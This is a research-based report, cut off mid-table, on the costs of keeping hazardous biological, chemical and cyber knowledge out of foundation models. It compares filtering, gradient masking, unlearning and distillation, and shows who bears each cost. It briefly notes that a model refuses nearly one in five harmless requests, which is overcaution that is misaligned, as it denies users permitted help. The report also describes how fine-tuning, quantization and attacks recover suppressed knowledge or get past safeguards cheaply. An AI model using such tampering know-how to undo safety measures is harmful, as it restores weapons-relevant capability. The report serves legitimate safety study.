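# Who should bear the cost of removing hazardous knowledge from foundation models

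## What removal means, and three ways of bearing its cost

A foundation model is an AI model that a company trains on broad data, much of it text from the web, and that other firms then adapt to many tasks. During training, it learns some facts and skills that would be of real help to someone building a biological or chemical weapon or planning a serious cyberattack. Researchers call this hazardous knowledge. A company can keep it out during training, remove it afterwards, or leave it in and add safeguards. All of these options cost money, and some also make the model less useful. Laws, court rulings and market prices can place the cost on the company that trained the model, on the firms that build on it, or on both.

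### From developer to user

The developer is the company or group that trains the model from scratch. A deployer uses the model in a product or in its own work. Deployers that also change the model, usually by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of data), are called modifiers. Users are the people at the end of the chain, who may be customers, staff or patients.

Real supply chains are longer and much messier than this. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) started from 36 providers of foundation models and used more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and similar documents to map a network of about 9,700 organisations. The network runs from chip makers and cloud companies through data suppliers and model developers to the firms that build applications. It leaves out private deals and has the most coverage around the big developers, so it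 probably misses many small deployers. In the paper's terms, an organisation is upstream of another if it supplies something that materially enables the other's AI work, and the recipient is downstream. These terms are relative, so a company that sells medical software is downstream of the developer whose model it uses and upstream of the clinic that buys the software.

Cen and colleagues also warn that responsibility fragments when many organisations produce a system jointly. Part of the reason is technical. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) describe an app that summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains the language model, another fine-tunes it, and two hospitals supply the fine-tuning data. They compare the result to a blended soup rather than Lego, because nobody can easily take the finished model apart and tell which contribution produced which behaviour.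 A firm also tends to know its direct suppliers but not its suppliers' suppliers, and it may be unable to reverse an upstream choice by changing its own part. A deployer that inherits hazardous knowledge may therefore not know what is in the model and have no way to remove it.

How much a deployer can do depends heavily on how it gets the model. Many deployers send text to the developer's servers, which run the model and return an answer. The weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, stay with the developer, who can filter the traffic, replace the model or close an account. A developer can also publish the weights, and anyone can then download them, run them on private hardware and change them. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes this freedom to modify the weights as the defining challenge for the safety of open models. According to Khawam (2026),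 in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the developer loses control at the moment of publication. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the capabilities of open models less than a year behind those of the leading closed ones.

### Hazardous knowledge and its stand-in

Measuring hazardous knowledge directly would require an exam on how to make weapons, which would itself help an attacker. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-option multiple-choice questions on which random guessing scores 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. An early version had 4,157 questions, and the conference version has 3,668. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of an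 open model, lists 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry, which leaves 1,987 on cybersecurity.

Each question tests knowledge that leads up to hazardous knowledge, is closely related to it or is a component of it. For instance, research on making known pathogens more dangerous comes before the development of new viruses, so a model that lacks knowledge of the first should also lack much of the knowledge needed for the second. To check that the public questions are a good proxy for hazardous knowledge, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Two open models, with 7 and 34 billion parameters, scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning (a change to a finished model that aims to make it lose chosen knowledge). This is decent support for the proxy, though it comes from only two models.

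Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks what an attacker would need, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine the facts into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. High scores are now common. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* lists scores between 78% and 86% for four open models on the biology questions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests that little can be concluded from high scores alone. It describes the help that models give with information at the planning stage as large and near its ceiling, but their practical help across the whole path to a weapon as low and uncertain.

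A middling WMDP score may not reflect knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% on the biology part. For their own work, they removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. The questions also mostly test facts, while laboratory work depends on practical know-how that people rarely write down, such as how to homogenise a tissue sample. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) uses separate troubleshooting tests for this know-how. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) says that written tests may not predict performance in the laboratory, and that a lower WMDP score does not show that a model has lost the capability.

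Developers' own safety thresholds, some of which *BioTIER* (2026) reviews, can distinguish helping people with basic technical backgrounds who want a known biological weapon from helping experts who want a new one. A WMDP score does not, so a developer that promised its customers a score under 30% would be promising less than it seemed to.

### Removal, suppression and guarding

Removal means the model lacks the knowledge. Suppression means the knowledge is still in the weights but does not appear in the model's outputs. Guarding leaves the model unchanged and checks its inputs and outputs.

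Developers usually suppress a capability through refusal training, in which they train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on controlling what models can do, argues that refusal training, like training on human preferences, mostly suppresses a capability, and that advanced methods can still draw it out. Refusals are also imprecise. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives averages across many kinds of harm for a new open-weight model, which refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. About one in nine harmful requests therefore gets through, and nearly one in five harmless requests does not get a plain answer.

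Guarding uses separate programs, usually classifiers, to check requests before they reach the model and answers before they reach the user. These filters protect only where somebody runs them, and Siddiqui and colleagues point out that a person who has downloaded the weights can leave them out. Even where filters and refusals are both in place, they do not stop everyone. In tests that the *International AI Safety Report* describes, sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

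Removal is harder to define, because nobody can cleanly find and delete a single item among a model's parameters the way they could in a database (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*). In practice, "removal" typically means training a new model on data that leaves the item out. Bogen and colleagues use "suppression" more broadly, to include output filters. Specialists call such retraining the gold standard, but Bogen and colleagues keep that phrase in quotation marks because models generalise. A developer could delete every picture of Spiderman from the training data and still get a model that draws something close to Spiderman.

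Retraining does at least provide a test. A model can give the same ignorant answers whether a fact has been removed or only suppressed, but further training can reveal the difference. The test compares the model with an "oracle", a model trained on the same data minus everything directly about the unwanted subject. Let *A*(*t*) be the best score in that subject that any attack in the test can reach after *t* steps of fine-tuning. If the knowledge was only suppressed, *A*(0) is as low as the oracle's, but *A*(*t*) then rises quickly while the oracle's rises slowly. If the knowledge was removed, the two curves stay close together.

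Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show that the difference is real. They trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and trained a second model of the same design, the oracle, on only the English. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs until the two behaved almost identically on text in both languages. Judged by its outputs alone, the bilingual model had lost its Korean. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model recovered the language much faster than the oracle learned it. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean at about the oracle's pace, so the bilingual model's advantage came from its old weights. The pattern was the same when they used multiplication and division in place of Korean.

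These models had 100 million parameters, so training a second one was cheap. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) puts the computing cost of a single large training run at up to hundreds of millions of dollars, so a frontier developer will rarely train an oracle just to check its work. It can instead fine-tune the model on hazardous text and see how quickly the knowledge returns, which is cheaper but less conclusive. A deployer that only reaches the model through a server, with no right to fine-tune it, can't run even this test and has to take the developer's word.

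The oracle, too, is an imperfect yardstick, because a developer might exceed it. *DETER* (2026) reports experiments with models of up to 1 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. The researchers removed medical documents from the training data and also used some of them during training to push the model away from the subject. The resulting models were substantially harder to teach medicine than models trained on filtered data alone. A model can therefore resist relearning better than one that never saw the material. Neither result shows how a model handles documents that someone gives it later. O'Brien and colleagues found that models with little biothreat knowledge of their own could still answer questions about biothreats when given the relevant passage.

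### One model, three deployers

Suppose that a developer sells access to a model through its servers and also publishes the weights.

A retailer uses the model through the servers to run a chatbot that answers questions about orders and returns. The retailer never holds the weights, and it would not notice if the model knew no virology.

A hospital leaves the model unchanged but adds retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and gives them to the model when it answers. Even if the developer has removed the hazardous knowledge completely, the documents the hospital chooses can make some of it available to the model again.

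A vaccine laboratory that downloads the weights and fine-tunes them on its own research is a modifier. It needs some of the knowledge at issue, because the virology behind a vaccine overlaps with the virology behind a weapon. Its fine-tuning may also undo a safeguard by accident. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary encyclopedia text, one method of suppression rapidly stopped working, while models trained on filtered data still lacked the knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest giving the restricted model to the public and the full one to approved users such as virology researchers. According to *BioTIER*, there is still little guidance on how to do this, and most policies assume that access is either public or private.

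### Work, payment and damages

Bearing the cost of removal can mean doing the work, paying for it, or paying damages if nobody did it and someone was harmed. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of the people and firms in AI supply chains, likewise treats preventing harm and making up for it separately. The three are easy to confuse because in a simple case one company does them all.

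In the example, the work, the bill and the damages can fall on three different parties. The developer's engineers do the work of filtering the training data. The developer then raises the price of each query, so the retailer pays. Economists call this shifting of a cost through prices or contract terms pass-through. The laboratory, which downloaded the model for free, fine-tunes it on material that restores what the developer took out and leaves its copy on a badly secured machine. An attacker uses that copy, and a court orders the laboratory to compensate the victims.

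People can also bear the cost of removal without paying money. If the developer removes so much virology that the model is useless for vaccine research, the laboratory loses a research tool, but the retailer is unaffected. Where no court awards damages, or the firm that owes them cannot pay, the victims bear the loss themselves.

A law can settle one of these matters and leave the others open. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes three options for governments concerned about modified models: put duties on the upstream developer, put them on the downstream firms that make the changes, or add no new regulation and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law (the law of compensation for harm). Duties determine who must do the work, and tort law determines who owes damages. Under any of these options, prices and contracts can still pass the cost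 to someone else. The duties can also shift, since the EU AI Act places its main duties on the "provider", and whoever modifies a model may in some cases become one.

Some people want the developer, the company that trains a model, to bear the cost of removal for everyone who later uses it. Others want each firm that deploys the model to bear the cost of dealing with the hazards its own use brings. A third group wants the developer and deployer to divide the cost according to what each can control.

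## What it costs to keep hazardous knowledge out during training

Only the developer can keep hazardous knowledge out of a model during training, because no deployer has the model yet. The developer therefore pays first, even if it later passes the cost on. The usual method is data filtering, in which the developer removes hazardous text from the training data and trains the model on the rest. Several large developers say they filter, but when O'Brien and colleagues looked at those statements in 2025, none gave precise details of what the developer had removed, how much, or how it had checked the result. O'Brien and colleagues report much fuller figures for their own experiment.

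### A keyword list and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues needed a filter that could run on hundreds of millions of documents with little compute, so they built it in two stages. The first stage is a list of terms. They gave a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, about 15,000 scientific papers on the biology they wanted to keep out and had it extract technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. They then had the model check that each term, taken alone, related to biological risk, and they dropped terms that were too common in harmless biology papers. This left 6,178 terms, including "filoviruses" and "bioinformatics".

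Software then searches every document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them go straight into the training data. About 91.6% of the documents in the main training set did so. Plain text search runs on ordinary processors, so this step costs very little.

The other 8.4% go to the second stage, a classifier. This is a small language model that O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents to tell hazardous biology from everything else. It gives each document a score between 0 and 1, and the filter removes any document that scores above 0.0105. They set the threshold this low because they preferred to lose harmless text rather than let hazardous text through, so the filter removes even documents that the classifier rated as very probably harmless.

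They trained models with several combinations of the two stages. Their "strong" filter skips the classifier and removes every document that the keyword list flags, which was 8.42% of the main training set and 9.36% of a smaller, more scientific set used at the end of training. Their "weak" filter treats the main set the same way but runs both stages on the smaller set, where it removed 4.96% of the documents.

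### What the filtered models lost

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Filtering left less text, so the filtered models trained on some of it twice to reach the same total.

On the 868 biology questions that models can't answer from the options alone, the unfiltered model scored 43.0%, the strongly filtered one 35.4% and the weakly filtered one 34.0%. Guessing gives 25%, so the filtered models still had some knowledge or some skill at guessing. In a harder version of the test, the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others. The unfiltered model then scored 36.3%, and the filtered ones scored 24.4% and 26.8%, about what guessing would give.

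Filtering barely changed general ability. The average over four standard tests was 56.1% without a filter, 55.5% with the strong filter and 57.9% with the weak one. Nearly all of the increase came from a single test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, so it does not show that filtering helps. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, the strong filter lowered the score by 1.7 percentage points and the weak filter by 0.1. These losses are small, but even the unfiltered model was not very capable, and a more capable model might lose more. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full set of biology questions.

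The filter's main advantage was resistance to attack. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on papers about hazardous biology for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models given safeguards after training. Comparable earlier studies ran between 8 and 3,000 steps. Still, O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, since anyone able to run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost.

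### The bill in operations and in chip-hours

Developers measure training in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. For each token, a model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to learn from the error. Training therefore takes about 6 × parameters × tokens. For these models:

6 × 6.86 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP

The actual training runs used more compute than the textbook estimate, about 8.32 operations per parameter per token, mainly because O'Brien and colleagues saved memory by repeating some calculations. That comes to 3.14 × 10²² FLOP. With both stages running on all the data, the filtering pipeline took 2.62 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.83% of the actual training compute and about 1.2% of the textbook estimate. Around 70% of the filtering compute went to set-up, in which large language models labelled and rewrote example documents and the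 researchers trained the classifier on them. Running the finished classifier over the data took only about 0.25% of the actual training compute.

The result is very different when measured in chip time. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in AI work, or 2,880 chip-hours. O'Brien and colleagues put a full training run at about 15,632 chip-hours. The table converts hours to dollars at $4 per H100-hour, a price taken from *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026).

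| | FLOP | H100-hours | Cost at $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training one model | 3.14 × 10²² | 15,632 | about $62,500 |
| Filtering its data | 2.62 × 10²⁰ | 2,880 | about $11,500 |
| Filtering as a share of training | 0.83% | 18% | 18% |

Filtering amounted to 18% of training when measured by time, but only 0.83% when measured by operations. The chips therefore did less than 5% as many operations per hour during filtering as during training. O'Brien and colleagues do not explain the gap, but the chips probably spent much of the time waiting for documents to load or for the keyword search, which the operation count leaves out. Whoever rents chips pays for them while they wait, so this run's cost was closer to 18% of training, though a well-engineered run might cost closer to 0.83%.

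Both shares should fall as models grow. The cost of filtering grows with the number of tokens, because the filter reads each document once and its classifier stays the same size regardless of the model being trained. The cost of training grows with the number of tokens multiplied by the number of parameters. Training a model ten times as large on the same text costs ten times as much, while filtering costs the same, so the 18% falls to 1.8%.

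Frontier models are far larger than these. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), that figure includes training after pretraining (the long first phase in which a model learns from raw text). A run of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 3,200 times the size of the one in the table. At the same speed and price, it would take about 50 million chip-hours and cost about $200 million.

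If such a model trains on 20 trillion tokens (an assumed figure), filtering that text at the rate O'Brien and colleagues achieved would take about 105,000 chip-hours and cost about $420,000, or 0.2% of the training bill. Even if this estimate is several times too low, compute for filtering would be a minor expense for a frontier developer. It is a much larger burden for a small developer, whose models are closer in size to those in the experiment.

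### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A filter that works on whole documents can discard a long, useful article because of one hazardous paragraph, or let through a hazardous sentence in an otherwise harmless article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens instead. They could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, while keeping biology. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters.

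A classifier marks each token in the training data as medical or not. In one version of the method, the model still receives the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. In the other version, which Rathi and Radford call removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never receives the original.

Rathi and Radford measured how much filtering slowed the learning of medicine by comparing the compute used to train a filtered model with the compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At their largest model size, removing tokens slowed learning more than 7,000-fold, and removing whole documents slowed it about 30-fold. Both effects grew with model size.

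But an attacker would not have to spend 7,000 times as much to undo the filtering. Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned the filtered models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered one, and compared the number of tokens this took with the number needed by a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method. At 1.8 billion parameters, the token-removal model needed 13 times as many tokens as the RMU model, and the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many. By this test, token removal is roughly nine times as hard to undo as document filtering, a far smaller advantage than the slowdown figures suggest.

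Token filtering also preserved more of the models' knowledge of biology than document filtering did for the same loss of medical ability, and scores in other subjects did not change. It made the models easier to control as well. When Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else, the token-removal model refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

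Rathi and Radford's classifier, which has 224 million parameters, has to read every token, while the classifier of O'Brien and colleagues read only the 8% of documents that a keyword list had flagged. Running Rathi and Radford's classifier takes a few percent of the compute needed to train a model of 1.8 billion parameters, and a far smaller share for a frontier model.

Labels are also harder to get, because marking up millions of single words by hand is so laborious. Rathi and Radford instead used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into features that people can describe. They picked out 600 features related to medicine, marked the tokens that strongly activated at least two of them, and extended the marks to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. They then trained the small classifier on these labels. When they flipped some of the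 labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can make up for a poor classifier by removing more text, but in their tests this made the models worse at everything.

### Putting the knowledge where the developer can delete it

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents selective gradient masking, a method meant to make labelling mistakes matter less. The model trains on the hazardous text, but training steers what it learns from that text into a small part of the network, which the developer deletes at the end.

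The method relies on gradients, the corrections that training works out for each parameter after each batch of text. Before training starts, the developer reserves a few units in every layer of the network and sorts the text into three groups:

- When the model trains on text labelled as hazardous, the whole network takes part in the prediction, but the corrections reach only the reserved units.
- When it trains on text labelled as safe, the reserved units are off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
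- When it trains on text that nobody has labelled with confidence, training runs as normal.

Once training is over, the developer sets the reserved units to zero.

Reserving units for hazardous knowledge also reduces the harm from hazardous text that slips through without a label. The reserved units soon specialise in the hazardous subject, so later unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes them too. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a model on children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The finished model was only about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

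Keeping hazardous knowledge out during training slows the model's learning of everything else. In a larger experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed biology. Its general knowledge matched that of an ordinary model trained with 5% or 6% less compute (the paper gives both figures). If the penalty stayed at 5% in a $200 million training run, it would come to $10 million, more than 20 times the estimate above for filtering documents. Nobody knows whether it would stay at 5%, since the models in these experiments were tiny.

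That money would mainly buy a model that is more useful in subjects close to the hazardous one. The strict filter removed all the articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, while the masked model kept some of that knowledge. The money would buy little extra resistance to attack compared with filtering. The masked model needed 92 million tokens of fine-tuning to relearn biology, the same as a model trained on strictly filtered text. A model trained on loosely filtered text needed 85 million, and one treated with RMU needed 13 million.

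With ordinary filtering, a developer that wants a restricted model for the public and a full one for approved users must train each one separately. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) that produces all the versions in one training run.

GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer of the network. The main part of the network is always on, and the virology module is also on when the model trains on virology papers. The resulting weight updates always reach that module, but they reach the main part only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). On ordinary text, GRAM switches on one randomly chosen module in a fifth of the batches, so that the main part learns to work with or without the modules. The developer switches off the virology module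 for customers without virology clearance. A developer that publishes its weights could delete the module first.

Roland and colleagues tested this on a model with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. They compared five versions of the model, one with all modules off and four with a single module on. These performed about as well as five separately filtered models, using a fifth of the total training compute. Modules can also be combined, so four can give up to 16 versions. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the results stayed close to those of filtering.

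The fivefold saving depends on the developer wanting five versions. A developer that wants a single filtered model saves nothing and has to build a more complicated network. Roland and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of training one model on filtered text and then fitting a small add-on for each subject. With complete labels, this did about as well as GRAM, but it got worse when several add-ons were on at once.

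GRAM's clearest advantage over both alternatives came when half the labels were missing. The filtered models then did as well on the subjects they were supposed to lack as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training, while GRAM did as well as one 60% of the way through. GRAM's resistance to attack is less certain, because Roland and colleagues fine-tuned on only about 500,000 tokens per subject, while O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million. Roland and colleagues also do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

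### What it costs to put the knowledge back

The value of any of these methods depends on how much an attacker must spend to undo it. Maiwald and colleagues measured this in October 2026 for protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will change a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and some leave viral proteins out of the training data as a safeguard.

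Maiwald and colleagues trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral protein sequences and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The damage grew with model size. The damage to predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins was statistically clear only in the two largest models.

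They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the excluded proteins, which restored almost all of the lost ability. The 3-billion-parameter model took the most compute, between 14 × 10¹⁸ and 24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 12 to 20 hours on one H100 at a total cost of $47 to $79. By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, that is less than 0.5% of the compute used to train the model originally. The cost rose with model size, and the next largest model, with 650 million parameters, took less than 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but nobody has measured it for one.

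They also estimate the cost of undoing O'Brien and colleagues' text filter, treating the longest of those fine-tuning attacks as enough to reverse it. By their estimate, one such run costs the attacker about $50 in chips, compared with the roughly $11,500 the developer spends on chips to filter the data.

But the comparison leaves out the cost of the attacker's data. Viral protein sequences are mostly public, so Maiwald and colleagues reasonably ignored the cost of finding them. For a language model, an attacker needs thousands of good documents on the hazardous subject and enough expertise to choose them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting them could cost tens of thousands of dollars, based on what it cost to make the WMDP questions and their accompanying datasets, but they admit that nobody has studied how much effort an attacker would need. If they are right, filtering protects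 much better when the hazardous material is scarce and scattered than when anyone can download it in bulk.

### Labels, tests and lost biology

Someone has to decide what counts as hazardous before any filter can run. O'Brien and colleagues did not have to pay for this because they started from 24,453 papers on risky biology and 66,360 on general biology that Li and colleagues had already collected for WMDP. A developer that also wanted to filter out chemistry or cyberattacks would need a new collection for each subject. The cost of collecting and labeling documents does not depend on the size of the model, and a developer can reuse the labels for its next one.

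Testing costs more than filtering. To find out which filter worked, O'Brien and colleagues had to train several complete models and attack each of them. The computing contract for all their training runs came to $476,000, about 40 times what the filtering run would cost at $4 an hour. A frontier developer would do most of its testing on small models, but a filter that works on those may not work on the large one. If the large model still has too much hazardous knowledge, the developer can pay for another full training run or try to remove the knowledge from the finished model.

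Filtering removes useful text along with the hazardous text, and this loss is the hardest to measure. On one labelled test set, the keyword list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The strong filter removed about 34 million of the roughly 410 million documents in the main training set. O'Brien and colleagues did not count the mistakes in the real training data, but they read random samples of the removed documents and concluded that the error rate was probably high. Even with the classifier's help, the filter had removed a news story about oil prices during the pandemic, an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament cut short by COVID-19, and a programmer's question about protecting software from being copied.

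A model loses little by missing an article about basketball, but the same samples included research on hepatitis B and Crohn's disease, which a doctor might well want a model to know about. Tests of general ability barely detect such losses because few of their questions are about medicine or biology, but tests closer to the subject do detect them. In the Wikipedia experiment, a model trained without only the biology articles did worse on medicine, chemistry and environmental science combined than one trained on everything, and the stricter filter lowered the score further. Even Rathi and Radford's token filter, the most precise of these, made the model slightly worse at biology. None of these studies estimates the loss in money. It is not part of the developer's computing bill, and it falls mainly on the hospitals, laboratories and students who would have used the knowledge.

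## What it costs to remove hazardous knowledge after training

A developer may discover only after training that a model has hazardous knowledge that the filter let through or that nobody filtered for. The developer can retrain the model on cleaner data, which costs as much as the first time, or try unlearning. Only the developer can filter the training data, but anyone who holds the weights can attempt unlearning, so after training it matters whether the developer or a modifier does the work.

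### Three ways to unlearn

Unlearning methods usually need some hazardous text and some ordinary text whose subject matter the model should keep. They also rely on the loss, a number that measures how badly a model predicts a text. Ordinary training lowers the loss. Lee and colleagues tested three methods, each from a different family:

- Gradient difference raises the loss on hazardous text and keeps it low on ordinary text. It minimises −*L*(hazardous) + *L*(ordinary).
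- Maximising entropy, or MaxEnt, pushes the model's predictions on hazardous text towards an even spread, in which every possible next token is equally likely. It minimises *L*(uniform) + *L*(ordinary), where *L*(uniform) measures how far the predictions are from even.
- RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes on. It pushes the activations for hazardous text in a random direction and holds those for ordinary text close to their original values.

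All three methods need little compute because they start from a finished model and train it only briefly. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, ten training steps with MaxEnt cut a small model's accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%. Its accuracy on addition and subtraction, which it was supposed to keep, fell from 88% to 80%. RMU did worse on both, leaving accuracy at 7% on multiplication and division and 62% on addition and subtraction.

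Unlearning needs only enough labelled examples to pick out the subject, while a filter has to judge every document in the training data. Lee and colleagues labelled less than 0.01% of the training data. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) used 567 short texts to unlearn hazardous biology and 894 for cybersecurity. Each run of its method took between 5 and 20 minutes on models with 8 to 15.7 billion parameters, which would cost less than $2 on a single chip at $4 an hour. Finding good settings takes longer. For the older methods it compared, a search over 30 trial runs took a median of five hours.

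### Why the knowledge comes back

Lee and colleagues trained a bilingual model to match the outputs of an oracle, a model that lacked Korean. The match was nearly perfect, but the training only suppressed the bilingual model's Korean. Real unlearning methods only approximate an oracle's outputs, so they are unlikely to do better. Models treated with any of the three unlearning methods relearned quickly in the same recovery tests, which used about 8 million tokens of Korean or, for 300-million-parameter arithmetic models, 2 million tokens of arithmetic.

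Sondej and colleagues offer an explanation for why attackers can recover hazardous knowledge after unlearning. They broke down a model's activity on hazardous biology into directions and ranked them by how much the activity varied along each. The strongest directions represented broad topics, such as viruses in general, and even common English words, while specialised details appeared in the weaker ones. Of the change the researchers examined, older unlearning methods put 33% to 41% into the 50 strongest directions, and a fine-tuning attack put 34% there. Unlearning therefore damages the parts of the model's activity that hazardous biology shares with ordinary text, and an attacker who repairs those parts also recovers the hazardous knowledge.

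### Unlearn, add noise, distil

Lee and colleagues' remedy is to move the wanted abilities into different weights through distillation, in which one model (the student) trains to copy the outputs of another (the teacher). When they distilled an unlearned model into a student with random weights, the student learned the ordinary abilities but relearned the unwanted subject much more slowly than its teacher, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data.

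Starting from random weights is expensive, because the student has to learn everything again. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried a version that damages the old weights without discarding them entirely:

1. Unlearn the subject with an ordinary method such as MaxEnt.
2. Make a copy of the unlearned model and add noise to its weights.
3. Distil the unlearned model into the noisy copy until the copy regains at least 95% of its teacher's ordinary performance, or has gone through the training data once.

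The formula for the noisy weights is:

θ(noised) = (1 − α) θ(unlearned) + αβ*N*

Here θ is the model's weights and *N* is random numbers of the kind used to start a new model. The mixing coefficient α ranges from 0, which leaves the weights unchanged, to 1, which discards them entirely. The noise scale β was usually 0.1 and mattered much less. A higher α makes the removal more durable, but the model takes longer to repair. With α at 0.6, the language models needed about 35% of their original training data to recover, and the arithmetic models needed about 20%.

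At its strongest setting, the method was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the compute and with only 0.01% of the data labelled. These figures come from small models and synthetic tasks. They also count compute in training steps, which leaves out the compute used to run the teacher model. Predicting a token takes about a third as many operations as training on it, so a teacher of the same size would add about a third to the method's compute. The total would then be roughly 80–107% of the compute for retraining, and most of the saving would be in labels.

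If the 60–80% figure is accurate, durable removal from the $200 million model in the earlier estimate would cost $120 million to $160 million. Filtering its data beforehand would have cost about $420,000. If the developer was going to distil the model anyway, as many do to get a smaller one that is cheaper to run, unlearning the large model first adds very little to the cost, although the large model itself still has the knowledge.

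It is uncertain how much durability a developer gains by matching filtered training, because *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions whether filtering itself protects much against tampering.

Lee and colleagues ran a separate experiment on hazardous knowledge, using the WMDP questions and Gemma-2-2B, a public model with about 2 billion parameters. They did not have its original training data, so they distilled on 300 million tokens of other text, 0.015% of the amount Google had used. Each run took about seven hours on one H200 chip, or about $28 at $4 an hour. Unlearning became more durable in both biology and cybersecurity, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off between durability and general ability. These runs used a mild α of 0.25. At 0.6, the model's MMLU score dropped from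 55% to 25%, the level of guessing. Lee and colleagues attribute the loss of general ability to the short distillation and expect that a developer with the original data and more compute would do better, though nobody has shown this for a large model.

### When compression undoes the work

Deployers often compress a model so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Developers usually store each weight in 16 bits. Compressing to 4 bits rounds each weight to one of only 16 values. This cuts memory use to a quarter and, according to *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026), makes the model two to three times cheaper to run.

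Rounding can also reverse unlearning. If unlearning moved a weight by less than the gap between two permitted values, the weight may round to the same value as before. For the methods that Sadhu and colleagues tested, the typical change to a weight was 47 to 828 times smaller than the gap at 4 bits. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains that compression to 8 bits is less of a danger because the gaps are about 16 times smaller than at 4 bits.

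The table gives some of the paper's results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. NPO is a gentler variant of gradient ascent (raising the loss) that keeps the model close to its original version, and MANSU is the paper's own method.

| | WMDP biology, before compression | WMDP biology, after compression | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.3% | not given | 60.3% |
| Gradient ascent on all weights | 26.0% | 31.0% | 23.5% |
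| Gradient ascent on three layers | 54.7% | 57.3% | 48.3% |
| NPO | 44.3% | 42.3% | 56.3% |
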